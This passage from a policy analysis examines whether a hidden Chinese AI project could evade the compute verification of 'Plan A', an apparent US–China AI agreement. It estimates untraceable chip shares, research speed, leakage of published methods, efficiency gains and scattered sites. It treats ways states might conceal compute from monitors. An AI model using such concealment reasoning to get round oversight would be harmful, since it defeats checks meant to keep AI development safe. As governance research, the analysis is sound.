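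Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Reliability is less certain. Baker and colleagues note that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a team that tries to defeat the systems, controls its own test plan and must publish failures. Without such tests, governments could not credibly estimate p, the chance of timely detection.

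### How large a hidden project could be

Plan A's estimates of hidden compute differ because they measure different things. Alexander reports that Plan A estimates that 98.5 per cent of existing chips would be traced, leaving 1.5 per cent. According to Hamamoto, in the plan each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. In the story, about 1 per cent of chip sales cannot be traced to a known location. Satellite images later help to find half of those chips, and the governments then offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who reveals the rest.

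Untraced chips would not all belong to one project, since some would be broken and smugglers' customers would have others. The supplement on covert projects therefore estimates how much compute China could divert without the United States getting clear evidence of a violation, if China began a year before the deal and did the job well. The estimate is between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, with 80 per cent confidence. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a co-author, gives a median of about 0.5 per cent.

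That median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by the plan's conversion, which fits its other numbers. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, the total is 280 million, and 0.5 per cent of that is 1.4 million.

The hidden project in the story is smaller, at about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of 1 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The figure of 1.5 million does not account for the chance that monitors later find the project. A careful government might choose a smaller project because it would be easier to conceal.

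These percentages are shares of the world's chips, not China's. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, roughly the share Epoch AI estimates for chips deployed since 2022, it would own 20 million of the 200 million chips. The 500,000 hidden chips would then be 2.5 per cent of its stock. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of seeing at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, but that would leave at most 300,000 hidden, fewer than the 500,000 the story assumes.

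Past smuggling is another reason for caution. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. That is more than the project in the story has, and was about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time. Many of those chips probably went to ordinary companies, whose data centres inspectors could find after a deal. But if a government took over even a sixth of a similar share, it would have 0.5 per cent of the world's stock, which is Plan A's median.

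### From hidden chips to speed of progress

The authors expect the hidden project to be slow because AI research uses compute for experiments as well as training. They say about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research before the deal, so the open projects together would have 200 times as much research compute as the hidden one.

Having 200 times less compute need not make research 200 times slower, since researchers can drop their least useful experiments first. A simple way to show this is

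speed of hidden project ÷ speed of open projects = (hidden compute ÷ open compute)^a

Here a measures how strongly speed depends on compute. If a were 1, the hidden project would need 200 years to do what the open projects could do in one. It would need about 14 years if a were 0.5, and less than six if a were a third.

The plan's calculation has more parts, but a value of 0.5 gives a similar result. In the plan's version of an unrestrained race, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year. The story implies that the hidden project would take about 14 years to get there, from about 2030 to 2044. Alexander reports that the plan's authors expect a hidden project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

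The table keeps *a* at 0.5 and varies the size of the project. Its last column gives the yearly chance of detection that would produce a 73 per cent chance of detection over the life of the project. That was the break-even level in the earlier starting case.

| Hidden project (H100-equivalents) | Years to do one year of open research | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (the story) | 14 | 9% |
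| 1.5 million (the authors' median) | 8 | 15% |
| 3.9 million (top of their range) | 5 | 23% |

A slow project is much easier to deter, because monitors have many years to find it. The table somewhat overstates their chances, since a discovery in the final months might come too late. It also shows how much depends on the choice of 500,000. A project of the authors' median size would reach superintelligence in about 2038 by this simple calculation, two years before the plan lets anyone else resume.

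Kokotajlo argues that anyone who fears a small hidden project could move fast should fear the present race even more. If such a project could reach superintelligence in two years, he says, the open projects could do so in a few months without a deal, because they have far more compute. With *a* at 0.5, they would need about seven weeks.

This is a good argument for wanting an agreement, but it doesn't show the agreement would hold. Under the deal, the open projects would not run at full speed. If a hidden project could succeed in two years, monitors would need a 48 per cent chance of finding it each year to reach the same break-even level.

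### When open research helps the hidden project

Plan A's openness about research would help anyone running a hidden project, who could use the published methods. One author estimates how much of the progress at open projects would leak under three policies. He assumes that half of all progress comes from better methods and data, and half from larger training runs.

| Policy | Methods and data that leak | Trained models that leak | Total progress that leaks |
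|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all research | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Let selected auditors report on it | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Keep research secret | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The post labels the methods column as the share "defended", but the totals work only if it shows the share that leaks.

If 38 per cent of the necessary progress came from outside the hidden project, the project would have to produce only the other 62 per cent, which would shorten 14 years to about nine, and eight years to about five. Secrecy would give the cheat less help but also leave outsiders with much less information about safety. The same author estimates that the public would see 90 per cent of the information needed for safety decisions if developers published everything, and almost none if they kept it secret.

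One draft agreement would let AI improve mainly through larger training runs, because a hidden project can copy a method but not a data centre. Critics on the forum LessWrong reply that open research could still produce a far more efficient learning method, which would then be available to everyone. The MIRI draft addresses this more directly by banning such research, but monitors would struggle to enforce the ban because so much research needs only a few chips.

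### Getting more from the same chips

Suppose the hidden project keeps adopting better methods but never adds to its 500,000 H100-equivalents. The next table shows how long it would take before that hardware could do the work that needed 100 million H100-equivalents in 2029, which is roughly what the open projects were using for research before the deal.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Years until 500,000 can do the work of 100 million |
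|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13 |
| 2 times | 8 |
| 3 times | 5 |
| 10 times | 2 |

Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate of threefold improvement a year, and IFP thinks the rate may now be tenfold or more. At either rate, the hidden project would catch up with the pre-deal open projects well before 2040. The deal would have to limit improvement to about 1.7-fold a year for catching up to take more than a decade.

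The plan is to slow the development of new AI methods. Safety rules would restrict them, and companies would have less reason to invent them if competitors could copy them at once. But *Five counterintuitive insights* predicts that many researchers would keep looking for improvements out of interest. Alexander accepts that the problem gets worse with time, and that agreements of this kind would stop working once academic computers could train a dangerous system.

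### Scattered sites and a growing stock of chips

In a hypothetical scenario, China builds the hidden project beneath a hydroelectric power station, which could supply it without a visible connection to the grid. The scenario includes calculations of how much power the project would need and how the smuggled chips would get there. A single site of this kind is vulnerable because inspectors could visit hydroelectric stations.

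Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, China could divide 500,000 H100-equivalents among 100 sites of 5,000. Even if this made training 30 per cent more expensive, it would add only about two years to the 14 in the simple model. It would, however, give monitors more sites to find.

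Plan A also makes counting harder by letting the world's stock of chips grow. In the story, the stock reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, 300 times the total at the start of 2029. To rule out a hidden project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, monitors would have had to account for 99.75 per cent of the stock in 2029 and 99.9992 per cent by 2034. Diverting one new chip in 100,000 would supply 600,000, more than the original project had.

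Plan A acknowledges that verification must cover a larger share of compute as the total grows, and it would place auditors in chip factories so that monitors could follow each new chip from the start. It favors growth because more compute puts lawful projects further ahead and lets developers choose safer methods that need more of it. Under the MIRI draft, monitors would have a smaller stock to track, but a hidden project would also have fewer lawful projects to compete with. One of Plan A's authors concedes that 100,000 hidden chips, which would give little advantage under Plan A, might matter a great deal in a world that had stopped building AI.

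### What a pause gives the hidden project

A reader on LessWrong asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years to finish work that the open projects were only a year from completing. The authors replied that it would have far less compute, and that by 2040 better technology, such as lie detectors and ways to check computing work without exposing private data, would let both sides be very confident that no such project existed. They were less sure about detection without these tools, but still thought monitors would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents.

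That reply relies on tools that may not be invented, including the lie detectors that Baker and colleagues advise against developing. Without such tools, the pause from 2035 to 2040 is the riskiest time, because the open projects would stay at the level of the best human experts while the hidden one could surpass that level.

The starting date matters as much as the length of the pause. The authors think their plan looks sound if it begins about a year before AI can automate programming, and safer if it begins earlier. If it begins when automation is already well under way, a hidden project would have much less left to do. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50 per cent chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. By his estimate, a deal in 2029 has about an even chance of coming too late for the conditions the plan assumes.

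### How sure the authors are

The AI Futures Project calls its work on hidden projects its current best guess. Team members had different intuitions about it, and the organisation has asked other researchers to improve the analysis. It has studied a hidden American project less closely, though the post *Five counterintuitive insights* suggests the United States could probably divert a similar amount of compute.

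That author estimates a risk of about 20 per cent that a hidden project would overtake the other parties to the deal, or come close enough to force them to react. He considers the collapse of the deal a bigger danger. A colleague estimates a 50 per cent chance that the agreement would break down or seriously weaken within ten years.

The two dangers could make each other worse. A state that expects the deal to collapse within a decade has reason to start a hidden project as insurance, even if the project alone would take 14 years to succeed. Destroying the new data centres would also make the hidden chips more valuable. If both sides fell back to the 200 million H100-equivalents they had in 2029, a hidden 500,000 would again equal 0.25 per cent of that total, up from less than 0.001 per cent the day before the destruction.
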